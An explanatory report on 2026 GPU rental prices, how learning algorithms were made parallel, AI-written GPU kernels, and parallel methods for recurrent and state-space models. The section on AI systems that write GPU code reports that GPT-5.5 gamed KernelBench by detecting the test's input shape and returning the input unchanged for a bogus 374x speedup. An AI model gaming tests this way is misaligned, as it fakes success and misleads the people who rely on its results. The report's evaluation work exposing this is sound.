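By the autumn, posted prices were rising as well. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand H100 rate from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to 钛媒体's Chinese business bulletin *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared an index of completed rentals from specialist providers, at $2.74, with a median advertised rate of $3.53.

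The table applies each price to the run of 10^26 FLOP, again at 40% utilisation.

| H100 price measure | Date | Dollars per hour | Cost of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contracts, SemiAnalysis | October 2025 | 1.70 | $120 million |
| One-year contracts, SemiAnalysis | March 2026 | 2.35 | $160 million |
| Composite index, SemiAnalysis | March 2026 | 2.80 | $190 million |
| Ornn index, from 정 | 7 September 2026 | 3.28 | $230 million |
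| Nebius on-demand rate, from 钛媒体 | 1 October 2026 | 4.50 | $310 million |
| Completed rentals, from EconoTimes | 16 October 2026 | 2.74 | $190 million |
| Median advertised rate, from EconoTimes | 12–18 October 2026 | 3.53 | $250 million |

Individual offers vary even more. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found H100s offered at $1.38 to $12.29 an hour. Contract prices matter most for a large training run, because companies don't rent 32,000 chips at the posted hourly rate. The biggest AI companies sign contracts for four or five years at prices they negotiate privately.

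Renters also pay for more than arithmetic speed. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but larger and faster memory, and in September it rented for 39% more on Ornn's index. The B200 rented for about twice as much as the H100 and had about two and a half times the 16-bit speed. Switching from the H100 to the B200 therefore gave customers only about 20% more arithmetic per dollar, far less than Epoch AI's purchase prices for Blackwell would suggest.

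### Why rents rose

Demand was the main cause. SemiAnalysis points to AI agents working through long tasks, image and video generation, and AI companies spending newly raised money on computing. New Blackwell capacity was fully booked months ahead, and customers who could not get it turned to older chips. An old chip can gain value in this situation. Its rent normally falls because a newer chip does the same work more cheaply, but that pressure disappears once the newer chip has sold out.

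The second cause was a shortage of memory, both the ordinary memory that an AI server's processors use and the high-bandwidth memory attached to each accelerator. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common types of server and low-power memory were on course to reach four and five times their year-earlier levels in the first quarter of 2026. In October, Nebius raised its rate for one type of ordinary processor by 25%. It raised its rate for the accompanying memory by about 41%, roughly twice the increase for any of its GPUs.

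Suppliers' margins made the effect larger. Server makers, unsure what memory would cost by the time they delivered, raised prices by considerably more than their costs had risen. Some rental companies then found that new clusters would no longer be profitable and postponed or cancelled them, which reduced the supply of chips for rent. Nvidia's margin of about 75% keeps prices high, but it explains a rise in prices only if it has grown. In November, rising costs led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for its 2028 financial year, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

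In the spring, SemiAnalysis expected that rents would probably keep rising as rental companies bought hardware early to avoid further price increases, tightening supply again. Buying early can also lead to a glut. At the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a surplus that had built up over a few weeks. Epoch AI's purchase data stop at the end of 2025, so they include neither the more expensive servers of 2026 nor any discounts on unsold ones.

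## How learning algorithms were rewritten for many cores and graphics chips

Rewriting software to use a parallel chip adds a cost beyond the chip's price. Machine-learning researchers did much of the early rewriting between about 2006 and 2013. Most later researchers have not had to repeat it, because a few shared libraries now contain the difficult parts.

### What makes a serial program hard to convert

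Steps that depend on earlier results are the hardest to run in parallel. Sometimes a programmer can regroup the work, for example by adding numbers in pairs instead of keeping a running total, but often no such regrouping exists.

Even independent steps can produce wrong results if they write to the same memory. Suppose a counter holds 10 and two cores each try to add 1. If both read the 10 before either writes, both write 11, and one of the additions is lost. The usual remedy is a lock, which prevents the error by letting only one core use the counter at a time, but the other cores have to wait.

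Dividing work unevenly also leaves cores idle. If four cores share a job and three finish in 10 minutes while the fourth takes 25, the job takes 25 minutes and the cores are busy only 55% of the time on average.

Moving data between processors can take longer than the computation. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a neural network with 250 million parameters. A graphics card needed only milliseconds per training image to compute a gradient, but copying that gradient, a gigabyte of data, to another machine would have taken at least 8 seconds over an ordinary office network.

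### Algorithms that need only sums

In 2006, Chu, Kim and colleagues at Stanford University looked for one way to parallelize many learning algorithms, instead of devising a separate method for each. In *Map-Reduce for Machine Learning on Multicore*, they pointed out that many algorithms use the training data only through sums. Each core can compute the sums for its own share of the data, and one core then combines the totals. Apart from rounding, this gives the same answer as the serial program.

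Linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, is a simple case. Suppose we want to predict a flat's monthly rent y, in hundreds of dollars, from its number of rooms x, and we have four examples: (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 5) and (4, 9). The line y = a + bx with the smallest total squared error depends on just five totals. They are the number of examples m and the sums of x, y, x² and xy:

b = (m·Σxy − Σx·Σy) / (m·Σx² − (Σx)²)

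a = (Σy − b·Σx) / m

One core takes the first two flats and another takes the last two.

| | Core 1 | Core 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| m | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Σx | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Σy | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Σx² | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Σxy | 10 | 51 | 61 |

The slope b is (244 − 200)/(120 − 100) = 2.2, and a is (20 − 22)/4 = −0.5. This last step takes the same few operations however many flats are in the data.

With n features per example instead of one, the sums over m examples take roughly m × n² operations and the final step takes roughly n³. If the final step runs on one core, the serial share is about n/m. The largest dataset Chu and colleagues used, from the US census, had 2,458,285 examples and 68 features, so the serial share was about 0.003%. This share shrinks as the number of examples grows, as Gustafson's argument requires.

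The group rewrote ten algorithms in this form and measured each on ten datasets, using a PC with two 700 MHz processors.

| Algorithm | What each processor adds up over its share of the data | Average speedup on two processors |
|---|---|---|
| Locally weighted linear regression | Weighted products of features and answers | 1.99 |
| Gaussian discriminant analysis | Counts, sums and products for each class | 2.08 |
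| Naive Bayes | How often each feature value occurs in each class | 1.95 |
| Logistic regression | First and second derivatives of the fit | 1.93 |
| Principal component analysis | Features and products of pairs of features | 1.94 |
| Independent component analysis | Gradient for the matrix that separates mixed signals | 1.94 |
| Support vector machine | Gradient from the examples nearest the boundary | 1.82 |
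| Neural network | Gradient for each parameter | 1.91 |
| k-means clustering | Positions of the points in each cluster | 1.94 |
| Expectation maximisation | Each point's estimated share in each cluster | 1.92 |

Some individual speedups on two processors exceeded 2, the expected maximum, because the serial versions had left their processor partly idle, which made the baseline a little weak. On a Sun server, the speedup grew almost in proportion to the number of processors, up to 16, although communication took a larger share of the time. The paper's most impressive figure, a 54-fold speedup for a neural network on 64 cores, came from a simulator that the group used in collaboration with Intel.

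Several of the ten algorithms repeat the summing many times. In k-means, for example, every round assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre and then moves each centre to the average of its points. The cores can share the work within a round, but the rounds still have to run in order. Some problems don't fit the scheme, such as finding which hidden subset of bits in a string determines the answer, when the answer depends on whether that subset contains an odd or even number of ones.

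### Why stochastic gradient descent did not fit

Chu and colleagues trained their neural network by batch gradient descent, which sums the gradient over all the training data before updating the parameters. On the census data, this makes one update per pass through the 2.5 million examples. Stochastic gradient descent updates the parameters after each example, so it would make 2.5 million updates in the same pass. Each update is less accurate because it uses only one example, but stochastic gradient descent usually reaches a good result in far fewer passes.

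The stochastic method is hard to divide among cores. For each example, a core has to lock the parameters, read them, compute the gradient, write the new values and release the lock, while every other core waits. Chu and colleagues chose the batch method for this reason, so their speedups compare a parallel batch program with a serial batch program. If the stochastic method needs only a hundredth as many passes, one core running it will finish before 64 cores that run the batch method 54 times as fast as one core would.

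Mini-batches are the compromise that most developers adopted. The program makes one update from perhaps 192 examples, and many processors can share the work.

Mini-batches also make better use of memory. With a single example, the processor fetches each parameter for just one multiplication and one addition. With 192 examples, it can use each parameter 192 times before fetching another. But the 192 examples then produce one update instead of 192, and beyond some size, larger batches do little to reduce the number of updates training needs.

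### Updates without locks

*HOGWILD!* (Niu, Recht and colleagues, 2011) kept the stochastic updates and removed the locks. Each core reads the shared parameters, computes a gradient from one example and writes its changes without waiting for the others. The hardware ensures that cores adding to the same number don't interfere with each other, but a core may still compute its gradient from values that others have since changed.

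The method relies on sparsity, meaning that each example affects only a few parameters. One test used 100 million film ratings from Netflix. The model described each of 480,189 users and 17,770 films with a short list of numbers, and each rating changed only the numbers for its own user and film. Two cores could interfere with each other only if they picked ratings with the same user or film.

For a simpler class of problems, Niu and colleagues proved a bound on the damage. Compared with a serial run, the number of updates that guarantees a given accuracy grows by a factor of

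1 + 6τρ + 6τ²Ω√Δ

Here τ is the largest number of updates that can occur between reading the parameters and writing the change. It is roughly proportional to the number of cores. Ω is the largest number of parameters that any example affects, Δ is the largest share of examples that affect the same parameter, and ρ is the largest share of examples that overlap with any one example.

The guarantee is weak at realistic values. For the Netflix data, ρ was 0.0025 and Δ was 0.0023, so with a lag of 10 updates and an Ω of only 2, the factor is almost 60. Hogwild did much better in experiments. On ten cores, it made 20 passes through the Netflix ratings in 301 seconds. An alternative in which the cores took turns needed 2,569 seconds for the same 20 passes and reached nearly identical accuracy. Taking turns took 62% longer than using a single core, so Hogwild was about 5 times as fast as a single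 core. On the other tasks, its speedup ranged from 3 to 9 times.

Taking turns was as fast as Hogwild only when each gradient took more than about a millisecond to compute, because waiting for a turn then hardly mattered. Gradients for large neural networks take at least that long. These networks also lack sparsity, since nearly every example changes nearly every parameter, so Hogwild's justification does not apply to them.

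### A consumer card against a desktop processor

Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, looked for parallelism inside each mini-batch. They used an Nvidia GTX 280 to train deep belief networks, an early kind of neural network that learns patterns from unlabelled data. The card, made for gaming, had 240 small arithmetic units and 1 gigabyte of memory, and cost about $250 when Raina presented the work in June 2009.

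To avoid moving data, the program kept all the parameters in the card's own memory throughout training and loaded examples in large chunks. Different groups of units worked on different examples, and within a group each unit computed a single number. Raina and colleagues illustrated the need to avoid moving data with the multiplication of two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, which took about 20 milliseconds. They attributed only 0.5% of that time to arithmetic and the rest to transfers. The 0.5% cannot be right, since it would require 20 trillion FLOP/s, and the gaming cards that Coates and colleagues used four years later reached about 1 trillion. Arithmetic more plausibly took a tenth of the time, but transfers would still dominate.

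The largest model in the speed comparison had 45 million parameters. The graphics card processed a million examples in 29 minutes, while a dual-core 3.16 GHz processor with a well-tuned matrix library took almost 35 hours, a speedup of 72.6 times. For the smallest model, the speedup was 12.9 times. One version of the paper's abstract gives a maximum speedup of 70 times, and another gives 55. Both report that the training time for a four-layer network with 100 million parameters fell from several weeks to about a day.

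Raina and colleagues credited the higher speedups to large matrices, which keep more of the card busy, but their timings suggest that most of the rise in speedup from 16-fold to 73-fold came from the dual-core processor slowing down. Between the second-smallest model and the largest, the number of parameters grew almost 11-fold. The card's time grew 9.4-fold, consistent with a slight gain in efficiency, while the processor's time grew 42-fold.

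### How much ordinary processors could gain

Vanhoucke, Senior and Mao at Google showed in *Improving the speed of neural networks on CPUs* (2011) how much speed an unoptimized program loses on an ordinary processor. They ran a trained speech-recognition network on one core of an Intel server chip and measured how long it took to process one second of speech.

| Version of the program | Seconds |
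|---|---|
| Plain code | 3.89 |
| Hand-tuned code without vector instructions | 3.09 |
| Vector instructions on 32-bit numbers | 1.36 |
| Vector instructions on 8-bit numbers | 0.47 |
| The same, with examples in batches | 0.36 |
| GPU, one example at a time | 0.49 |
| GPU, batches of 128 | 0.02 |

The final processor version was more than ten times as fast as the plain code and recognised words just as accurately. Most of the gain came from the vector unit, which held four 32-bit numbers or sixteen 8-bit ones. Compilers could use vector instructions automatically to some extent, but Vanhoucke and colleagues found the resulting code far slower than code that used them explicitly.

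The tuned processor was slightly faster than the GPU without batches, but the GPU was 18 times as fast with them. Training can nearly always use batches, but a phone that has to respond to a spoken question immediately may not be able to.

### From 16,000 cores to a few graphics cards

Google also tried using large numbers of ordinary processors. Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012), in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, trained a network with a billion connections on 1,000 machines with 16,000 cores in total. They split the network across machines and let different copies update the parameters without synchronizing. After three days of training on 10 million images, none labelled as showing a face, the network contained a detector for human faces.

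In the same year, Alex Krizhevsky and two colleagues at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, which won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Training on 1.2 million labelled images took five to six days on two GTX 580 gaming GPUs with 3 gigabytes of memory each. The network's size was limited mainly by the GPUs' memory and by how long the researchers were willing to train it. They expected that faster GPUs and larger datasets would be enough to improve the results.

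Coates and colleagues then repeated much of the Google experiment with graphics cards. They used machines with four GTX 680 cards each, linked by a fast network. Three machines could train a neural network of over a billion parameters in a couple of days, and sixteen trained one with 11.2 billion parameters in about three days. However, the larger neural network's best face-detecting unit was right 86.5% of the time, compared with 88.2% in one with 1.8 billion parameters.

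Cheap arithmetic explains only part of this saving. The 12 cards in three machines could perform at most about 12 trillion FLOP/s. If the Google run involved a similar amount of arithmetic, each of its 16,000 cores averaged less than a billion FLOP/s. The size of Vanhoucke's speech network suggests that one core using vector instructions performed about 4 billion. Google's cores probably spent much of their time waiting for data from other machines, a delay that a three-machine system largely avoids.

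The graphics cards were hard to program. Coates and colleagues' initial code for the most important calculation ran at 300 billion FLOP/s, less than a third of what the card could do. Each unit in their network took input from only a small patch of the image, which left gaps in the matrices that the fast matrix routines did not handle. They rearranged the units into blocks, with all the units in a block taking input from the same patch, so the work became a series of ordinary matrix multiplications. Speeds rose to between 700 and 890 billion FLOP/s. Few research groups had the expertise for this, and Coates and colleagues suggested packaging the results as libraries.

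### Libraries and compilers

Both Stanford groups wrote their GPU code in CUDA, Nvidia's system for doing general arithmetic on graphics cards. A CUDA program consists of kernels, small programs that thousands of threads run at once. The programmer decides what each thread does, which data to keep in the chip's small, fast memory, and when threads must wait for one another.

Most researchers never write a kernel. Nvidia supplies libraries of tuned kernels, including cuBLAS for matrix operations and cuDNN for the common operations of neural networks. PyTorch, a free framework, lets a researcher describe a network in a few lines of Python. It calls the libraries for each operation and works out the gradient computation automatically. When a new chip arrives, Nvidia's engineers rewrite the kernels, and the same Python program runs faster. These users have partly regained the automatic speedups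 that Sutter said were over.

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-line PyTorch setting that sends 32-bit matrix multiplications through Nvidia's matrix circuits at slightly lower precision. This can make a large multiplication up to eight times as fast.

Compilers help with operations that no library provides. If a network applies three simple operations to a million numbers, three separate kernels each read and write the whole list, which takes 6 million memory accesses. A fused kernel reads each number once, applies all three operations and writes the result, which takes 2 million. PyTorch's compiler, Inductor, generates GPU kernels automatically from the researcher's code (Poddar, Prasad and colleagues, *KernelOPT*, 2026). Triton, a language based on Python, gives programmers more control. They describe what happens to a block of numbers, and the compiler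 divides the block among threads.

These tools have concentrated the difficult work among a few specialists. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) says Triton makes kernels easier to write, but that top speed still typically takes substantial expert effort. According to *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), a paper from Snowflake and Carnegie Mellon University, expert teams need months to produce the best kernels for each new chip design. Even Nvidia's own kernels fall well short of the hardware's limits for many input sizes.

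The libraries also tie users to one supplier. Nearly all GPU computing passes through CUDA, and most of CUDA is closed, as Stapleton (2026) notes in *Reverse Engineering the CUDA Software Stack*. Meta uses chips from Nvidia and AMD as well as its own, partly to reduce costs. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes the long history of Nvidia-specific software as an obstacle to training on the AMD chips. A cheaper chip therefore saves money only if the price difference exceeds the cost of adapting the software.

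### AI systems that write GPU code

Language models can now write kernels, but measuring the quality of those kernels has proved difficult. The standard test, KernelBench, dates from 2025 and has 250 PyTorch programs that a model must replace with faster CUDA code. In May 2026, Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested seven models on it. By the usual scoring, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, produced code that ran 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch.

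Much of this gain was an artefact. The standard test ran PyTorch with the fast matrix setting switched off, so a model could beat that baseline by calling Nvidia's library with the setting on. Some of the generated code also exploited the test instead of doing the required computation. One task was to replace every negative number in a list with zero, but the test used only positive inputs. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked for the test's input shape and returned the list unchanged, for an apparent speedup of 374 times.

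Zhang, Yu and colleagues switched the setting on and added hidden tests with negative, very large and very small inputs. GPT-5.5's code fell to an average of 0.88 times PyTorch's speed. The table breaks down the results, counting the fastest correct answer out of five attempts.

| GPT-5.5 on each type of task | Problems solved correctly | Average speed relative to PyTorch | Problems on which it was faster |
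|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 99% | 0.90 | 52% |
| Chains of operations | 99% | 0.85 | 65% |
| Whole networks | 96% | 0.92 | 32% |

Even with an average below 1, the kernels can still be useful, because a developer can time both versions and keep the faster one, which would save time on about half of the problems. But 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels needed more memory than PyTorch, which can matter more than speed when a model barely fits on the chip. The models that wrote the kernels also could not run their code and improve it, as programmers normally do, and stronger models have appeared since.

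The choice of baseline matters for other results too. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists speedups of 409 to 1,958 times over a PyTorch reference. Speedups that large probably reflect a slow reference more than an exceptionally fast kernel.

Agents do better when they can test and revise their code. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* reports substantial gains over PyTorch on Nvidia's B200, using code that was checked for correctness and included no CUDA written by people. The agents used about 1.9 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, that would cost about $9,500, much less than employing an expert team for several months. *JustGoal* (2026) gave its agents only the goal and the constraints, with no expert advice. It reports that their kernels outperformed the experts' on 11 operations from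 current language models.

Expert knowledge still helps, however. *Ask, Don't Equip* cites a kernel-writing contest in which agents did better on every kernel with directions from experts than the same agents did alone. The two findings are compatible because an agent can surpass the published code and still benefit from a good suggestion.

AI could reduce the work of adapting code most where no good library exists, as with old serial programs and less common chips. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) trained small models to translate ordinary C programs into CUDA. On two sets of programs, 69% and 81% of the translations were correct, with average speedups of 6.9 and 5.9 times. Someone still has to find the incorrect translations. In November 2026, Together AI launched a system whose agents rewrite kernels for AMD's MI355X. Cross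 (2026) reports in *GPU Kernel Optimization Gets 3.7x Boost via Together AI* that the system lets a chip produce up to 3.7 times as many tokens when running a trained model. An engineer has to approve every change before it is used.

With such tools, programmers spend less time writing fast code and more time checking it, and they could adapt software to a new chip in days instead of months. Amdahl's law still limits the gain. Doubling the speed of a kernel that accounts for 10% of the running time shortens a training run by only 5%. A new kernel also has to produce the same output as the old one, so it cannot remove a dependence between steps that is part of the model itself. Recurrent networks had such a dependence because they read text one word after another, and researchers could remove it only by changing the model.

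## How models of sequences were made parallel

A recurrent network, the standard design for language models until about 2018, processes a text one word at a time. It keeps a state, a list of numbers that summarises the words so far, and updates it with each new word:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the word at position t, written as a list of numbers, and hₜ is the state after that word. In the simplest version, f multiplies the old state by a matrix, adds a contribution from the new word, and squeezes each resulting number into the range from −1 to 1.

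If the state has D numbers, each update takes about D² multiplications, so the T updates for a text of T words take about T × D². With 1,000 words and a state of 1,000 numbers, that is about a billion multiplications and about as many additions. An H100's ordinary arithmetic units could do them in about 30 microseconds if they were independent, but each of the 1,000 updates has to wait for the one before it.

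Developers can use some of the idle units by processing many texts side by side. But *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that parallelism within each text matters most when texts are long, because memory limits how many long texts fit on a chip at once.

### Removing the recurrence

Vaswani and colleagues introduced the Transformer, the design behind most of today's large language models. It replaces the running state with attention, which connects each position directly to all earlier ones. From each word, a layer computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. To get the output at position 500, the layer multiplies its query with the keys at positions 1 to 500, turns the 500 results into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the 500 values. None of this requires the output at position 499, so the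 layer can compute all positions at once with a few large matrix multiplications.

This works in training because the whole text is available from the start. A mask gives later words zero weight so that the network cannot copy the word it has to predict, and a single pass over a 2,000-word passage yields about 2,000 predictions to learn from. A trained Transformer still has to write new text one word at a time, because each word becomes part of the input for the next.

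Attention takes more work than a recurrent layer on long texts because it compares every position with every other. For a text of T words, each represented by a list of D numbers, attention takes work proportional to T² × D, while a recurrent layer takes work proportional to T × D². For a sentence of 50 words and lists of 512 numbers, attention needs about a tenth as much work as a recurrent layer. For 100,000 words and lists of 4,096 numbers, it needs 24 times as much. The Transformer's other layers process each position separately, so their work grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

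Vaswani and colleagues count a whole matrix multiplication as one operation, so they list the number of sequential operations in an attention layer as constant. But adding 500 weighted values in pairs takes nine rounds, and the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. This is still far fewer than the 500 successive updates a recurrent network would need.

The larger Transformer model trained for three and a half days on eight of Nvidia's P100 chips. Its English-to-German translations scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality. A recurrent system from Google had scored 24.6 with about the same estimated training arithmetic, 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The Transformer therefore gained parallelism on sentence-length inputs without needing more arithmetic.

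Gonzalez (2026), in *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation*, writes that recurrent networks lost a "hardware lottery", meaning that they fell behind because they were poorly suited to the available chips. Interest in them has revived because a trained recurrent network's state stays the same size as it generates text. A Transformer's memory use grows with the text, since it has to store the keys and values of all earlier words.

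### Linear recurrences and the parallel scan

Some recurrences can run in parallel without any change to their result. Suppose the state is a single number and each step multiplies it by one number and adds another:

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ

Two steps in a row give

h₂ = a₂(a₁h₀ + b₁) + b₂ = (a₂a₁)h₀ + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

which is again one multiplication and one addition. A program can therefore merge two steps into one before it knows the state they start from. The merging is associative, like the addition of a list of numbers, so the program can group the steps in any way it likes. A parallel scan uses this freedom to compute the states at all positions in a few rounds.

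For example, four steps might have the multipliers 0.5, 2, 0.5 and 3 and the added numbers 3, 2, 1 and −4. Starting from h₀ = 2, the serial method gives 4, then 10, then 6, then 14. In its first round, the scan merges steps 1 and 2 into "multiply by 1, add 8" and, at the same time, merges steps 3 and 4 into "multiply by 1.5, subtract 1". In the second round, it combines the merged steps 1 and 2 with step 3 alone, and also with the merged steps 3 and 4. Each state can then be computed directly from h₀.

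| Steps merged | Ready after | Multiply by | Then add | State, from h₀ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The start | 0.5 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 and 2 | Round 1 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| 1 to 3 | Round 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 to 4 | Round 2 | 1.5 | 11 | 14 |

The serial method uses 8 operations, while the scan uses 20, counting 12 for the four merges and 8 for applying the results to h₀. As *PaPi* (2026) notes, a scan does more operations than the serial loop but can run many of them at once. For four steps, the gain hardly justifies the extra operations, but for 1,024 steps, ten rounds of merging replace a chain of 1,024 updates. A variant with about twice as many rounds needs about two merges per step, so the total work still grows in proportion to the sequence length.

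A scan runs in logarithmic time only with enough processors. *Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) gives the running time for a sequence of T steps on P processors as proportional to T/P + log T, which is Brent's bound applied to the scan. With a million steps and 10,000 processors, the first term is 100 and the second is about 20. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) found that the time for their simplest scan on an Nvidia A100 grew with the logarithm of the length up to roughly 260,000 steps, and then in proportion to the length because the chip was fully occupied.

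### State-space models

The scan is the basis of many recent sequence models, including S5 and Mamba, according to *Parallelizing MCMC Across the Sequence Length* (2025). These are state-space models, networks whose recurrence is linear in the state. Their layers also contain nonlinear operations, but these come after the recurrence and apply to each position separately.

In a real model, the state is a list of D numbers and aₜ is a D × D matrix. A serial step multiplies a matrix by a list, which takes about D² operations, but merging two steps multiplies two matrices, which takes about D³. For a state of 1,000 numbers, a merge takes about 1,000 times as many operations as a serial step.

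S5, introduced in *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (Smith, Warrington and Linderman, 2022), avoids this extra computation by making the matrix diagonal, so each number in the state evolves independently of the others. A merge then takes about D operations, and the whole scan about T × D. S5 averaged 87.4% on a benchmark of very long sequences and was among the best models of its time. In its basic form, S5 uses the same matrix at every step. In Mamba, the matrix depends on the current word, so the network can learn to keep or discard information depending on the input.

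Newer linear models often split the text into chunks. They compute the recurrence within each chunk as matrix multiplications and pass a state from one chunk to the next. *M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) explains that this keeps the work proportional to the text's length and uses the GPU's matrix circuits.

Restricting a recurrence to linear steps reduces its expressive power. *PRISM* (2026) states that a scan requires aₜ and bₜ not to depend on the state. The network can therefore decide how to treat a word based only on the word itself, not on what the recurrence has stored so far.

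Danieli and colleagues tested this with parity, the task of saying whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. A single layer of Mamba2 was right 51% of the time, about chance, while two nonlinear recurrent networks were right every time. They attribute Mamba2's failure to linearity, but a linear recurrence can compute parity by starting at 1 and multiplying by −1 whenever a one appears. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier work showing that Mamba fails because it normally allows only positive multipliers, and that it can learn such tasks when negative multipliers are allowed. The parity result is therefore weak evidence against linear recurrences in general. Better evidence comes from tasks such as tracking five objects through a series of rearrangements, which diagonal linear recurrences cannot do, according to theoretical results.

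Linear models are also worse than Transformers at retrieving exact details from earlier in a text, because their state has a fixed size and new information can overwrite old. Several production models therefore alternate recurrent layers with attention layers.

### Solving for all the states at once

Nonlinear steps usually cannot be combined into a simple formula. If each step squares the state, two steps raise it to the fourth power and ten steps raise it to the 1,024th. For most formulas, the combined expression grows just as quickly. For decades, computing the states in order therefore seemed to be the only option.

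Lim, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Parallelizing non-linear sequential models over the sequence length*, found a way around the problem with a method they called DEER. *DeepPCR* (2023) introduced essentially the same idea independently. The program guesses the states at all positions, then improves the whole list in repeated rounds by Newton's method, which replaces a curve with a straight line near the current guess. In each round, the program computes

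h′ₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ) + Jₜ(h′ₜ₋₁ − hₜ₋₁)

where h is the old guess and h′ the new one. Jₜ, called the Jacobian, is a D × D matrix that gives how much each number in the output of f changes when each number in the previous state rises slightly. The old guess is known everywhere, so f and Jₜ can be computed for all positions at once. What remains is a linear recurrence in h′, which a parallel scan can solve.

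As an example, take hₜ = hₜ₋₁²/4 + 1 with h₀ = 1, and guess that every state is 1. The Jacobian is a single number, hₜ₋₁/2.

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After round 1 | 1.25 | 1.37500 | 1.43750 |
| After round 2 | 1.25 | 1.39063 | 1.48340 |
| Correct value | 1.25 | 1.39063 | 1.48346 |

After two rounds, h₃ is correct to almost four decimal places, although the program has never computed it from the correct h₂. The method is worth using when a few rounds bring thousands of states this close to their correct values.

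Training also needs gradients, which are easier to parallelize. The backward pass through a recurrent network is linear even when the network is not, so it takes only one parallel scan. Developers could compute the states serially and still run the backward pass in parallel.

Lim and colleagues tested DEER on a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a widely used nonlinear recurrent network. They report that DEER can compute the states of sequential models up to about a thousand times as fast as the serial method, but they expect large gains only when the state is small. Complete training runs sped up less, but still more than tenfold in some cases.

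According to Gonzalez, all the ingredients had been in the literature for at least thirty years. Harold Stone published a forerunner of the scan in 1973, with an early parallel computer, the ILLIAC IV, in mind. Gonzalez suggests that part of the delay came from the large amount of computation and memory each Newton round needs, which GPUs with thousands of arithmetic units and gigabytes of memory can supply much more easily. If so, cheap parallel processors made a wasteful algorithm worth using, as well as speeding up existing ones.

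### Making each round cheaper

In every round, the full method needs memory proportional to T × D² for the Jacobians and work proportional to T × D³ for the scan. For one layer and one text of 2,048 tokens, with a state of 4,096 numbers, the Jacobians contain 34 billion numbers. At 16 bits each, these numbers take up 69 of an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. The scan also does thousands of times as much arithmetic as the serial method.

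Gonzalez, Warrington and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable and Stable Parallelization of Nonlinear RNNs*, proposed keeping only the diagonal of each Jacobian. This quasi-Newton method, quasi-DEER, reduces the memory and work of the scan to T × D, which would shrink the Jacobians in the example above from 69 gigabytes to 17 megabytes. The straight-line approximation is less accurate, so the method may need more rounds, but each round takes so much less computation that the method often finishes sooner. The paper also introduced ELK, which limits how far the guess can move in each round. This helps when plain Newton rounds would overshoot and produce enormous numbers.

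Two older methods approximate Jₜ even more crudely, and *A Unifying Framework for Parallelizing Sequential Models with Linear Dynamical Systems* (Gonzalez, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) shows that they fit the same formula. Picard iteration replaces Jₜ with the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged, so the scan becomes a running sum. Jacobi iteration replaces Jₜ with zero and needs no scan, but a correction then moves only one position along the text in each round.

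### Why some recurrences converge quickly

With any of these choices, the method reaches the exact answer in at most T rounds. The starting state h₀ is correct, so the first round computes h₁ correctly, the second computes h₂ correctly, and so on. This guarantee has little practical use, because T rounds of scanning take much longer than T ordinary steps.

*Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models* (Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues, 2025) shows that whether far fewer rounds are enough depends on what happens to a small disturbance. If the state is nudged slightly, the difference after t steps is roughly the original nudge times e^(λt), where λ is called the largest Lyapunov exponent. The difference fades if λ is negative, which makes the system predictable, but grows exponentially if λ is positive, which makes the system chaotic, like the weather.

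In a predictable system, an error in the guess at position 10 hardly affects position 100, so distant parts of the text can settle at the same time. In a chaotic system, a tiny error at position 10 grows into a large one by position 100, so the later states cannot settle until the earlier ones are almost exactly right.

For sufficiently stable systems, the number of rounds grows with log T, where T is the sequence length. Each round requires a scan of depth log T, so the total depth grows with (log T)². The proof does not cover every predictable system, because errors in a predictable system can grow a great deal before they shrink. In the worst case, this initial growth increases exponentially with T.

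Gonzalez and colleagues tested the Newton method on the Lorenz system, a simplified model of air currents and a standard example of chaos, with an exponent of 1.02. The method needed 30,000 rounds to compute 30,000 steps. They also tested it on an observer of the same system, a program that tracks the system by constantly correcting its own state with measurements. Those corrections make small errors fade, so the observer's exponent is negative, at −6.28, and the method needed only three rounds.

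Systems with exponents close to zero are harder to classify. Chua's circuit, with an exponent of 0.02, took 697 rounds, while the Rössler system, with an exponent of 0.01, took 29,288. On recurrent networks running on an H100, the Newton method was about ten times as fast as serial evaluation for predictable networks but took about ten times as long for chaotic ones.

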